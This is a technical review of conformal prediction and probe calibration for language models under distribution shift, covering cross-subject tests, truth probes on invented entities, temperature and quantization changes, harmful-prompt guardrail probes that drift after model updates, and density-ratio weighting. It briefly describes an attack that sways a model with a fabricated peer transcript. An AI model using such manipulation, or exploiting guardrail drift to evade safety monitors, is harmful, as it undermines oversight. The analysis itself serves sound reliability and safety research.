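In published experiments where calibration and test conditions differed, the failures of conformal limits ranged from a loss of a few percentage points of coverage to a false-positive rate 15 times its target. The size of the failure depended on what changed and where the scores came from. Only some of the experiments used a trained probe. Others used output probabilities or a different signal from the hidden states, so their results may not carry over to probes. Ashok and May's transfer test used probes, but their 90% rule had no proven limit that the transfer could violate.

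### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of conformal prediction on multiple-choice questions from a subject outside the calibration set. They suggest that this setup is closer to many practical applications than a random split.

Later work uses MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. The conformal method returns a set of options for each question, and miscoverage is the share of questions whose set lacks the right one. In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calibrated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one discipline and tested it on another. They report significant violations of their 28% limit on miscoverage. The scores came from the model's outputs, such as the probability of an option and how often the model chose it in repeated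 samples.

This method could not have guaranteed a limit much below 28%. It builds each set from sampled answers, so if none of the samples is right, no threshold can put the right answer in the set. The limit therefore cannot be lower than the share of calibration questions with no right sample. The experiment based its limit on the highest such share in any discipline. A probe that labels a single answer has no such minimum, because either "correct" or "wrong" always applies.

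*SConU* attributes the failure to the model's uneven knowledge. If a model is strong in health and weak in mathematics, health questions have lower nonconformity scores, and a threshold calibrated on them is too low for mathematics. A model that is strong in both subjects might have similar scores in each, so whether the mismatch causes a failure could depend on the model.

*SConU* also reports excess miscoverage when calibration and test questions came from the same discipline, and attributes it to outliers that break exchangeability. That explanation is doubtful, because random splits of one pool are exchangeable. If the average miscoverage over 100 splits is clearly above the limit, the procedure is a more likely cause. One possible cause is dropping calibration questions that have no correct sampled answer, a step that *SConU* itself criticises in earlier methods. Such questions can't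 be dropped from the test set, because their answers are unknown.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tried to reduce the cross-subject damage with a score based partly on hidden states. Their method, Layerwise CP, uses the model's own output layer to turn the hidden states at every layer into next-token probabilities. It does this twice for each sampled answer, with and without the question in the context, and computes

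LI = Σ over layers of (1/*T*) × [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer)],

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer. A large value means that the question makes the answer much more likely. This is an internal signal but not a trained probe, since no classifier learns from labelled examples. The method rescales the values for each question to lie between 0 and 1, then averages them with the share of samples that gave the same answer. Half of the score is therefore still an output statistic.

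The cross-subject test covered five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Average miscoverage was 11.9% for Layerwise CP and 14.4% for SConU-Pro, the stricter of the two versions of SConU. Layerwise CP also returned smaller sets, averaging 1.8 options compared with 2.2 for SConU-Pro. It did better on both measures for all five models.

It is less clear whether either method met its target, because the table with these averages doesn't list one. The paper plots cross-subject results at targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. When the calibration and test questions matched, Layerwise CP's average miscoverage on MMLU-Pro was 8.7% at the 10% target and 16.9% at the 20% target. Its cross-subject average of 11.9% fits a 10% target best, since at 20% it would mean that coverage improved when the subject changed. If the target was 10%, both methods exceeded it, Layerwise CP by about 2 percentage points and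 SConU-Pro by more than 4.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* argues that internal signals rank answers better than output statistics, particularly when the subject changes, but it explicitly does not claim to restore validity under a change of domain. It also argues that methods which reweight the calibration data, such as Lin and colleagues', still rely mainly on surface features to judge which questions are similar. A better ranking can make the sets smaller and the loss of validity less severe, but the threshold still comes from questions on a different subject.

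### Screening out unusual questions

SConU deals with mismatch by declining questions that look unlike the calibration set. It measures each question's predictive entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. It then computes a conformal p-value for the new question, based on how many calibration questions have entropy at least as high, and declines to answer if the p-value is at or below a chosen level. At a 5% level, it declines at most 5% of questions that are exchangeable with the calibration set.

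SConU-Pro counts a calibration question only if the conformal method, calibrated on the other questions, would have covered its correct answer. *SConU* presents both versions as valid p-values. But SConU-Pro's p-value is never larger than the other version's, so it can reject exchangeable questions too often. If the method failed to cover 10% of the calibration questions, and these had the highest entropies, SConU-Pro would reject about 15% of exchangeable questions at the 5% level. The extra rejections make the system less useful but don't reduce its safety.

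Shifts that the test misses are more serious. The test examines one question at a time, so it can miss a change that is obvious in a whole batch. For example, if every question in a new subject had an entropy near the 80th percentile of the calibration set, each would get a p-value of about 0.2, and the system would decline none of them.

The test also can't detect a change in how often confident answers are right. If the entropies keep the same distribution, the system still declines about 5% of the new questions, however many of the low-entropy answers are now wrong. A test on probe scores has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of a probe that relied on exact years.

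### Statements about invented places and drugs

Test data may also include statements that fit neither of a truth probe's two labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A language model can't have learned whether such a statement is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mixed these statements with true and false ones in three datasets, on city locations, medical indications and word definitions. They tested trained probes on 16 open-weight models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

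Three of the probes were linear classifiers trained only on true and false statements, using the hidden state at the last token. A conformal step turned their scores into label sets. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted a statement as "neither" if its set was empty or contained both labels. The probes frequently gave a single confident label to statements about invented cities, which should have counted as "neither".

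The coverage guarantee doesn't prevent these confident mistakes, since a probe score doesn't measure how unusual a statement is. The conformal step can't correct them when its only labels are "true" and "false", because neither is right for a statement about an invented city. A stricter alpha would have left both labels in more sets, turning some of the mistakes into abstentions. The paper's main text doesn't give the alpha used for these results, so it is hard to judge how much a stricter one would help.

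Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL, trains one classifier to recognise true statements, one for false statements and one for neither, then combines their outputs into three probabilities before the conformal step. It also searches all the tokens in a statement for the ones that indicate its label. sAwMIL did much better than the two-label probes, but unlike them, it was trained on statements with invented names. A simpler three-label classifier that used only the last token performed about as well in the last-token test, so much of the improvement there seems to come from including the third kind of statement in the training data.

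sAwMIL's search across tokens mattered more when conditions changed. The two-label probes got much worse when the researchers applied them to every token and kept the label with the highest score. They gave confident labels even to words such as "the" and "city", which come before the statement has asserted anything. Taking the highest score over many tokens also gives a probe more chances to be confidently wrong, as happens when a system picks the best-scoring of several answers.

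In a second test, each probe classified statements from the datasets it had not been trained on. The two-label probes transferred poorly, and sAwMIL transferred best. Scores were Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect classification and around 0 for guessing. The labels became less accurate, but these scores don't measure whether the label sets kept their coverage on the new dataset. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also caution that invented names are only a stand-in for real gaps in a model's knowledge. A real but obscure town might produce different activations from a made-up one.

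### Changing the temperature or quantization

Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the questions and model weights the same and changed only the settings for running the model. They tested eight models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters under 12 settings, combining three numerical precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The nonconformity score was one minus the output probability of a label.

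The table shows coverage, against a 90% target, when the deployed model ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Each number is an average over the eight models. The "worst" column uses the calibration setting that gave the lowest coverage for each model.

| Dataset | Coverage, matched settings | Coverage, mismatched (average) | Coverage, mismatched (worst) | Labels per set, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
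| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 7.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 2.0 |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 1.6 |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 1.0 |

Lowering the temperature after calibration can exclude the right option from the prediction set. Changing it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities of single-token options and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a question has ten options. At a temperature of 1, the right one has a probability of 0.10, one wrong option has 0.30, and the other eight have 0.075 each. At 0.5, the right option's probability falls to 0.07 and its nonconformity score rises from 0.90 to 0.93. A threshold of 0.91, calibrated at a temperature of 1, now excludes it.

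Coverage fell most on MMLU-Pro, but the prediction sets there were not very useful even with matched settings, since they averaged 7.1 options and most questions have ten. With mismatched settings, the average set shrank to 4.0 options, which would look like an improvement to someone without the correct answers.

A system can have low coverage and still accept few wrong answers. When Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed the precision at 4 bits and averaged over deployment temperatures, the worst coverage for Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14 was 22.0%. The average set contained 0.222 labels, so about 78% of the sets were empty and nearly all the labels in the others were right. A system that abstains on empty sets would have made few mistakes, though it would also have answered few questions. When the same model was deployed at a temperature of 0.5, its coverage on this dataset averaged 94.6% across the mismatched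 calibration settings, which was above the target.

The contribution of each setting is less clear. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause failures when the other is fixed, but their summary results fix a setting only at deployment, while the calibration runs still vary in both. On MMLU-Pro, average coverage under mismatched settings was 64.8% when the deployment temperature stayed at 0.5 and the precision varied, and 84.2% when the precision stayed at 4 bits and the deployment temperature varied. These results show that coverage is vulnerable at low deployment temperatures, but they don't measure the effect of quantization alone.

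Calibrating under every setting and using the highest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases. On MMLU-Pro, this increased the average set size only from 7.1 to 7.5 options. A second method, which estimates the current setting from the model's output probabilities, produced sets of 8.6 options. Pooling the calibration data from all 12 settings gave only 68.6% coverage, because the deployed model used a single setting, not the mixture.

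The temperature results probably overstate the risk for a probe that reads a fixed text, because the model's hidden states for that text don't depend on temperature. This experiment can't show how much quantization would change a probe's error rate.

### Replacing the model under a fixed probe

The most direct measurements of an outdated threshold on a trained probe come from safety filters. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign calibration prompts. Apart from a small-sample correction, this is the false-acceptance rule with benign prompts in place of wrong answers. They then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or the threshold.

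Across 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in seven. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. The share of harmful prompts the probe caught also rose, from 40% to 79%. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model, the false-positive rate fell by about 95% and the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 74% to 37%.

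AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 even where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations increases the share above a fixed threshold from 1% to about 15%. If harmful scores rise by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change. In the actual updates, the spread of the scores changed too. A model based on the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of Shire and Kim's 63 preregistered cases.

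This suggests a check that needs no new labels. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and uses a normal curve to estimate the new false-positive rate. Among the probes at different layers in the first group of updates, the check flagged 92% of those whose false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on falls in AUROC flagged only 2% of them. The check also cleared 90% of the remaining probes.

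The operator can also recompute the threshold from the same prompts. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate back to 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. Stored false statements could be used the same way for a truth probe, but a correctness probe would need newly labelled answers.

The repair also depends heavily on accurate labels. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the benign prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, and the recomputed threshold then caught no more than 1.7% of harmful prompts. Crude grading could accidentally cause the same failure in a correctness probe. Suppose 1,000 calibration answers are labeled wrong, but ten of them are good answers that a string-matching test rejected because of their phrasing. If the probe rightly gives those ten very high scores, at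 alpha = 0.01 they could raise the cutoff so high that the system accepts almost nothing.

How often an update does damage seems to depend on its type, though the evidence is mixed. Eight of the nine comparisons in the first group, which mostly went from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, showed at least a doubling. In the second group, which mostly compared successive instruction-tuned versions or training stages, only three of nine showed a change of more than a factor of two. But the two groups differed in their data and in how the model read the prompts, and Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference in results to the type of update.

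### Adapting the probe during each answer

A probe could instead adjust to each new question. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ORCA, a method that does this for early stopping, the task for which Wu and colleagues used fixed probes. After each reasoning step, a linear probe scores the hidden state. If the score reaches the threshold, the system stops and returns the current answer. Otherwise, ORCA adjusts the probe's weights slightly, as if the step were labelled "not yet correct". The probe adapts to the hidden states of unfinished reasoning on this question, so its score should jump when the hidden states change. The weights return to their starting values before the next question.

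Zhou and colleagues trained the probe's starting weights on 3,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, and used Learn then Test on another 1,000 to choose the stopping threshold, with a 10% limit on the error rate. They then applied the probe and threshold to other benchmarks without recalibrating. The table shows the share of reasoning steps saved and the error rate for Qwen2.5-32B. The last row shows results for a variant that first maps the hidden state to fewer dimensions.

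| Probe | Same source: saved / error | MATH-500: saved / error | GPQA-Diamond: saved / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 38.0% / 10.5% | 24.8% / 0.8% | 64.3% / 27.0% |
| Adaptive | 47.5% / 11.0% | 63.7% / 2.3% | 71.5% / 30.0% |
| Adaptive, fewer dimensions | 41.4% / 10.3% | 67.0% / 2.1% | 66.5% / 21.0% |

On test questions from the same source as the calibration questions, the error rates slightly above 10% are well within chance variation for about 900 problems. On MATH-500, all three probes had error rates far below the limit, and the adaptive probes saved more than twice as many steps as the fixed one. The change of benchmark had made the fixed probe too cautious, and adaptation recovered much of the lost savings.

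The probes failed in the opposite way on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Every probe had an error rate at least twice the 10% limit, and the simpler adaptive probe did worse than the fixed one. When Zhou and colleagues trained the probes to predict agreement with the model's final answer instead of correctness, error rates on GPQA-Diamond were 32% to 33%. The variant with fewer dimensions averaged 7.6% error across five benchmarks, but only because low error rates elsewhere offset its 21% on GPQA-Diamond. The other three benchmarks were sets of 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, too few to show whether the 10% limit held.

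The error rate also excludes problems that the model never solves, and it counts a stop as successful if the model had reached the right answer at any earlier step. If the model found the right answer but switched to a wrong one before stopping, the user would see the wrong answer and the stop would still count as a success. The share of wrong answers reaching users could therefore be higher than the error rate in the table.

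ORCA's theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the risk stays within the limit if calibration and test questions are drawn independently from the same source and the system handles both in the same way. The guarantee still holds when the probe updates its weights during a question, because the probe starts afresh on each question. The result for one question therefore depends only on that question and the random choices made while answering it, so Learn then Test can treat the whole adaptive procedure as a single fixed rule.

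According to the paper's abstract, the method gives valid confidence estimates under distribution shift, including a change in prompts between development and deployment. But the theorem does not cover questions from a new source, and the GPQA-Diamond results show that the limit can then fail by a wide margin. Zhou and colleagues note that if the deployed procedure changes, an operator should recalibrate or correct for the difference, for example by weighting the calibration data.

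## How weighting repairs the proof under covariate shift

After a covariate shift, the calibration set may still contain the right kinds of questions, but in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani and colleagues correct the proportions by weighting each calibration score by its density ratio, which is how many times as common its input is in the test population as in the calibration population. They prove that this restores coverage of at least 1 − alpha. The theorem requires the true density ratios, but an operator usually has to estimate them.

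### Which item is the test item?

The unweighted proof relies on the test item being equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 items on the combined list. Under covariate shift, some items are more likely than others to be the test item, but we can calculate each item's probability.

Suppose 5% of calibration questions and 95% of test questions are medical, and the rest are about geography. We have one calibration question and one test question, one medical and one about geography, but we don't know which is which. The probability of drawing a geography question for calibration and a medical one for testing is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The probability of the opposite is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The medical question is therefore the test question with probability 0.9025/0.905, or about 99.7%.

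The same reasoning works for a longer list. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of input *x* in the calibration population, *p*′(*x*) its density in the test population, and *v*ᵢ = *p*′(*x*ᵢ)/*p*(*x*ᵢ) the density ratio of item *i*. If item *i* is the test item and the draws are independent, the density of the whole list is

[product over all items *j* of *p*(*x*ⱼ) P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)] × *v*ᵢ,

where *y*ⱼ is the label of item *j*. The part in brackets is the same whichever item is the test item, so

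P(item *i* is the test item, given the unordered list) = *v*ᵢ / (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ₊₁).

The weights don't depend on the labels because P(*y* | *x*) is the same in both populations. If it also differed, each weight would need an extra factor P′(*y* | *x*)/P(*y* | *x*), which an operator can't estimate without labelled test answers.

### From weights to a threshold

Let *v* be the density ratio of the new question. The weighted threshold takes three steps.

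1. Add up the weights of the calibration items and the new item, and divide each weight by the total to get its share.
2. Sort the calibration items by the nonconformity score of their true label.
3. Let *q* be the lowest score at which the shares of the calibration items up to that point add up to at least 1 − alpha. If they never do, *q* is infinite.

To see why this gives the right coverage, suppose we knew the true-label score *r* of the new answer. We could then set a threshold from all *n* + 1 scores, and *r* would be at or below it with probability at least 1 − alpha, because each item's share is its probability of being the test item. We don't know *r*, so the method treats it as infinite. This can only raise the threshold, so coverage is still at least 1 − alpha.

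With equal weights, every share is 1/(*n* + 1), and the method is ordinary split conformal prediction. Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that the exact guarantee depends on the new item's share, which has the same effect as the "+1" in the unweighted formula for *k*.

The weighted threshold depends on the new question through *v*, so two questions with the same probe score can get different label sets. An operator who prefers a single threshold can leave *v* out. This reduces coverage, but Pournaderi shows that the reduction becomes negligible in large calibration sets if the squared weights have a finite average.

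The standard result also requires that the test distribution not depend on the particular calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. An operator who used the calibration results to decide which questions to send to the system would break this condition.

### When 1,000 questions are worth 55

Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration questions are medical and 950 are on other subjects, while 95% of test questions are medical. If the mix of questions within each group is unchanged, each medical question gets a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19 and each of the others gets 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. The 50 medical questions then carry 95% of the total calibration weight.

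The effective sample size is roughly how many equally weighted items the weighted set is worth. The usual formula is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 18,053 ≈ 55.

With 55 calibration questions, coverage at alpha = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.04 across calibration sets, compared with 0.0095 for 1,000 equally weighted questions. Average coverage is still at least 90%, but an operator with a single calibration set could easily get 85%. Tibshirani and colleagues call the effective sample size formula a popular heuristic, and found in an experiment that it accounted for almost all of the extra spread in coverage.

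For large calibration sets, the effective sample size is about *n* divided by the average weight of a test question. That average is 18.05 here, and it equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that for any given shift and any threshold rule, there are score distributions on which coverage varies at least as much, up to a constant factor, as it would with a calibration set of the effective sample size.

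A few large weights need not be a serious problem. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the test population. Its members get a weight of about 21, but the average weight of a test item is only 1.2, so the calibration set's effective size is only about a sixth smaller than its actual size. Pournaderi's guarantee for a single calibration set is more conservative, because the misses might fall mainly on heavily weighted items. When alpha is 0.05, it uses the average weight of the 5% of test items with the largest weights. That average is 5.2, which reduces the effective size to about a fifth of the actual size.

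If the operator can recognise medical questions, it is simpler to compute a separate threshold from the 50 medical calibration questions. At alpha = 0.1, four medical scores lie above that threshold. At most four lie above the weighted threshold when the new question is medical, so the other 950 questions add almost nothing. Weighting is more useful when the change is gradual or doesn't follow clear groups.

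### Questions too unusual to answer

Suppose the calibration weights add up to 200 and a new question has a weight of 25. The new question then has 25/225, or about 11%, of the total weight, which leaves about 89% for the calibration scores. At alpha = 0.1, a finite threshold requires the calibration scores to have at least 90%, so the threshold is infinite, both labels stay in the prediction set, and the system abstains whatever the probe score is.

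A finite threshold requires the calibration weights to add up to at least nine times the new question's weight at alpha = 0.1, and at least 99 times at alpha = 0.01. In the medical example, the calibration weights add up to 1,000, but a medical question has a weight of 19, so at alpha = 0.01 they would need to add up to at least 99 × 19 = 1,881. The system would therefore abstain on every medical question, and medical questions make up 95% of the test stream. Avoiding this would take about 1,900 calibration questions with the same mix, or a smaller set with a larger share of medical questions.

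If a kind of test question never occurs in the calibration population, its density ratio is infinite. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) defines the prediction set for such cases to include every possible label, and shows that coverage then holds even without overlap between the two populations. With the true weights, the method therefore abstains on these questions instead of missing the correct label. This protection is lost if the estimated weight is finite where the true weight is infinite.

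### The same weights for a false-acceptance limit

The false-acceptance rule uses only wrong answers, so it needs to know how much more common an input is among wrong test answers than among wrong calibration answers. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is

*p*′(*x* | wrong) / *p*(*x* | wrong) = *v*(*x*) × P(wrong) / P′(wrong),

where P′(wrong) is the share of wrong answers in the test population. The probability of being wrong given *x* cancels because it is the same in both populations. The remaining factor, P(wrong)/P′(wrong), is the same for every answer. If the error rate rose from 30% to 60%, every weight would be halved and every share would stay the same. Tibshirani and colleagues note that their method needs the weights only up to a constant, so the operator doesn't have to know the test error rate.

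The rule accepts a new answer if

(*v* + total weight of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high) / (*v* + total weight of all wrong calibration answers) ≤ alpha.

Calibrating only on wrong answers shrinks the effective sample further. Suppose 30% of calibration answers are wrong in both groups of the example, giving 15 wrong medical answers and 285 others. Their effective sample size is about 17. A new medical answer starts with 19/319, or 6%, of the total weight, and each wrong medical calibration answer that outscores it adds another 6%. The system accepts the new answer only if this total is at most alpha. At alpha = 0.1, the answer must outscore all 15, and a wrong medical answer does so with probability 1/16. At alpha = 0.05, the system can't accept any medical answer.

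Label shift requires different weights, and Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with the method that uses them. In the earlier example, where the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 50%, each wrong calibration answer gets a weight of 5 and each right one gets 0.56.

### Joint error and error among accepted answers

Bai and Jin extend SCoRE to covariate shift. For answers that are simply right or wrong, their weighted rule for joint error accepts a new answer if

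(*v* + total weight of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high) / (*v* + total weight of all calibration answers) ≤ alpha.

The proof again lists the new answer together with the calibration answers. Only the highest-scoring wrong answers on the list could be accepted, and together they have at most an alpha share of the total weight. The probability that the new answer is one of them is therefore at most alpha.

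To control error among accepted answers, SCoRE computes a weighted e-value for each answer in a batch. The underlying estimate is the left-hand side of the joint-error rule, multiplied by the batch size and divided by the number of batch answers above the cutoff. The batch answers in the denominator need no weights because they already come from the test population. The procedure then works as in the unweighted case and limits the average share of accepted answers that are wrong.

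With known weights, both limits hold for any sample size. With estimated weights, Bai and Jin prove them only as the sample size goes to infinity, provided the estimates converge to the true weights and come from data outside the calibration and test sets. They also describe a version in which the operator adjusts the estimated weights to satisfy an extra balancing condition, and it is then enough for either the weights or a model of the probability of error to become accurate.

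Another approach converts the weighted calibration set into an unweighted one. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage*, Pournaderi describes a method by Park and colleagues that keeps each calibration item with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. The kept items are independent draws from the test population, so any of the unweighted rules applies to them, including Learn then Test. In the medical example, this keeps all 50 medical questions and about three of the others, close to the effective sample size of 55. In the rare-subgroup example, it keeps only about 5% of the calibration set, because a few large weights lower the other items' chances of being kept. The selection is random, so two operators with the same data can get different cutoffs.

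Pournaderi also describes a weighted form of Learn then Test that uses every calibration item. It multiplies each item's loss by the item's density ratio, then tests whether the average is below the limit. The weighted losses can be as large as the largest weight, so the test needs more data to certify the same cutoff.

### Estimating weights with a classifier

To estimate density ratios, an operator can train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from test inputs. This requires a sample of test questions, but not correctness labels for their answers. If the classifier gives a question probability *c* of coming from the test sample, the question's estimated weight is *c*/(1 − *c*). With equally large samples, a perfect classifier would give the medical questions in the example a probability of 0.95, and so a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Unequal sample sizes multiply all the weights by the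 same constant, which has no effect.

A prediction of *c* = 1 makes the weight infinite. The random forest that Tibshirani and colleagues used sometimes gave this value, so they limited *c* to between 0.01 and 0.99. This caps the weight at 99 but may also hide a real lack of overlap between the calibration and test data.

Lei and Candès prove that coverage with estimated weights is at least

1 − alpha − ½ E|*v̂*(*X*) − *v*(*X*)|,

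where *v̂* is the estimated weight and the average is over calibration inputs. If both sets of weights average 1 over the calibration population, the last term is the total variation distance between the reweighted calibration population and the test population. Suppose the operator estimates that 90% of test questions are medical when the true share is 95%. The weights are then 18 and 0.105 instead of 19 and 0.053, the last term is 0.05, and the guarantee drops from 90% to 85%. Ignoring the shift altogether would make the term 0.9, which leaves no guarantee at all.

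The bound depends on the true weights, so an operator can't calculate it from the estimates alone. It also assumes that the relation between input and correctness doesn't change. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, drop that assumption and bound the actual risk in terms of the error in the weights and the change in the relation. But that change is just as hard to measure without labels.

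Lei and Candès fit the weights on training data, separately from the calibration set. In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi shows that fitting them on the calibration inputs need not do harm in large samples. If the density ratio follows a model with a fixed number of parameters, doing so can make coverage vary less than the true weights would. However, an operator who estimates this variation by resampling has to recompute the weights for each resample.

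Lei and Candès also show that, in their regression setting, coverage approaches the target if either the weights or the predicted quantiles of the outcome become accurate. An ordinary probe score can't make up for inaccurate weights in this way, even if the probe is perfectly calibrated, because an answer that scores 0.95 is much more likely to have a low true-label nonconformity score than one that scores 0.5. If the mix of such answers differs between calibration and test, coverage changes unless the weights correct for it.

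Other methods estimate weights without a classifier. *KMM-CP* uses kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights so that the weighted averages of many features of the calibration inputs match the averages for the test inputs. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) fits a threshold that varies with the input and adds a penalty that aligns the threshold function with the true density ratio, without estimating that ratio directly. These methods may reduce estimation error, but they can't provide evidence about inputs that are missing from the calibration population.

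### What should the weights depend on?

The theorem holds for any input, as long as the relation between that input and correctness is stable and the two populations overlap. It doesn't determine which input to use for a probe. A more detailed input makes a stable relation more plausible but overlap harder to achieve.

The full text of the question and answer usually meets the first condition but, as explained earlier, almost never the second. Lin and colleagues consider it statistically and computationally infeasible to estimate density ratios on full prompts, so they replace each prompt with an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. Typical embeddings still have 384 to 1,024 dimensions, and a large shift can give a test prompt a far greater weight than any calibration prompt, in which case the test prompt's label set includes every label.

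Lin and colleagues avoid this by replacing the new prompt's weight with a number that depends only on the calibration set, by default the largest calibration weight. All test prompts then share one threshold, and the method accepts more answers. But this removes a safeguard, since the method no longer abstains just because a prompt is unlike anything in the calibration set. The embedding must also retain whatever makes questions hard for the model. If two questions have almost the same embedding but the model answers only one of them correctly, a change in how often each occurs can change the relation between embedding and correctness.

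The weights can also be estimated from the activations the probe uses, which reflect how the model processes the question, but the same problem is then worse. With 4,096 activations per question and 2,000 questions in total, a linear classifier can almost always separate the calibration and test samples perfectly, even if both come from the same population. Its estimated weights would then depend more on the size of the samples than on any shift. Strong regularisation, which keeps the classifier's coefficients small, prevents this but may also hide real differences. Compressing the activations to a few dimensions makes the ratio easier to estimate, but the relation between those dimensions alone and correctness must then be the same for calibration and test questions.

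The probe score is a single number, so its density ratio is easy to estimate from a few hundred unlabelled answers. But weighting on the score assumes that an answer scoring 0.8, for example, is equally likely to be right in both populations, and this may not hold when the topic changes. Weighting on the score would not help the earlier probe that relied on exact years.

Even when the scores do change, weighting on them may only partly correct the false-acceptance rate. In the earlier example, wrong answers' scores move from N(0, 1) to N(0.8, 1), and the false-acceptance rate rises from 10% to 32%. Suppose that right answers follow N(1.53, 1) on both topics and that 30% of answers are wrong on both. With unlimited data, weights based on the score would raise the cutoff from 1.28 to only about 1.49, and 24% of wrong answers would still pass. This is because the weights can reflect only the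 change in how common each score is among all answers. At a score of 1.5, wrong answers have become 2.4 times as common, but answers overall have become only 1.17 times as common, because most answers with that score are right.

Sometimes the operator knows what caused the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues consider a low-dimensional cause that affects a high-dimensional input, which then affects the outcome. If the distribution of inputs for each value of the cause stays the same, the density ratio of the full input equals that of the cause. For a probe, the cause might be the topic. If only the mix of topics has changed, the operator can weight by topic, which requires knowing only each topic's share of the test stream. This works only if the distribution of questions within each topic is unchanged. If users' medical questions are more obscure than those in the calibration set, weighting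 by topic won't correct for the difference.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows how much the choice of input can matter. An attacker changes a model's answers by adding a transcript of what its peers supposedly said, while the question stays the same. If the input is defined as the question alone, every weight is 1 and weighting has no effect. Including the transcript makes this a covariate shift, but the attacker can keep changing the transcript, so there is no fixed test population from which to compute weights.

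### Certifying low error and a minimum acceptance rate

A weighted rule can keep its error limit by abstaining on almost everything. An operator may therefore want a certificate that at most a share alpha of accepted answers is wrong and that the system accepts at least a share *b* of test questions. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how much data this takes under covariate shift. The procedures it considers must either certify a cutoff that meets both conditions or refuse, and may certify a cutoff that fails either condition only with a small probability.

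The difficulty depends on how close *b* is to the highest acceptance rate that is possible without breaking the error limit. If the maximum is 60% and the operator asks for 50%, the slack *s* is 0.1. Liu and colleagues prove that certification requires roughly

*b*/(*κs*)² labelled calibration answers and *b*/*s*² unlabelled test questions,

up to constants. Here *κ* is how far the error rate of the last answers accepted near the maximum exceeds alpha. Halving the slack quadruples both requirements. With known density ratios, a procedure exists that needs only this much data, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

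When the operator knows only that no weight exceeds some bound *B* of at least 2, no procedure can match these rates across all such shifts, as Liu and colleagues prove. Their proof sets both the error limit and the minimum acceptance rate at 50%. For any valid procedure and any amount of data, there is a case with a slack of 0.25 in which the procedure refuses at least half the time. The theorem doesn't rule out certification in easier cases, but a bound on the weights isn't enough to guarantee it.

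The weights can vary in an arbitrarily fine pattern, so two questions that look alike may have very different weights. The heavily weighted questions may be the ones the model gets wrong. If no question occurs twice, unlabelled data may not be enough to detect the pattern.

Certification becomes possible again if the operator divides the inputs into *K* groups in advance and the density ratio is constant within each group. The operator then has to estimate only *K* weights from the data. With the paper's method, this can take a number of calibration inputs proportional to *B*²*K*, although Liu and colleagues don't prove that every method needs that many. Topics could serve as groups if the mix of questions within each topic stays the same. When Liu and colleagues deliberately made weights and error rates vary together within groups, their certificate could not detect this variation and sometimes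 approved rules that violated the guarantees.

### Avoiding density ratios

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method that protects against a class of shifts the operator chooses in advance. The operator lists features of the input, such as indicators for ten topics, and the method fits a threshold that varies with them. Coverage then holds under every shift whose density ratio is a weighted sum of those features. With topic indicators, this includes any change in the mix of topics, and the operator doesn't have to estimate the new mix. The method still assumes that the relation between input and correctness is stable, and it has no exact guarantee for shifts outside the class. Listing more features protects against more shifts but requires more calibration data to keep the label sets small.

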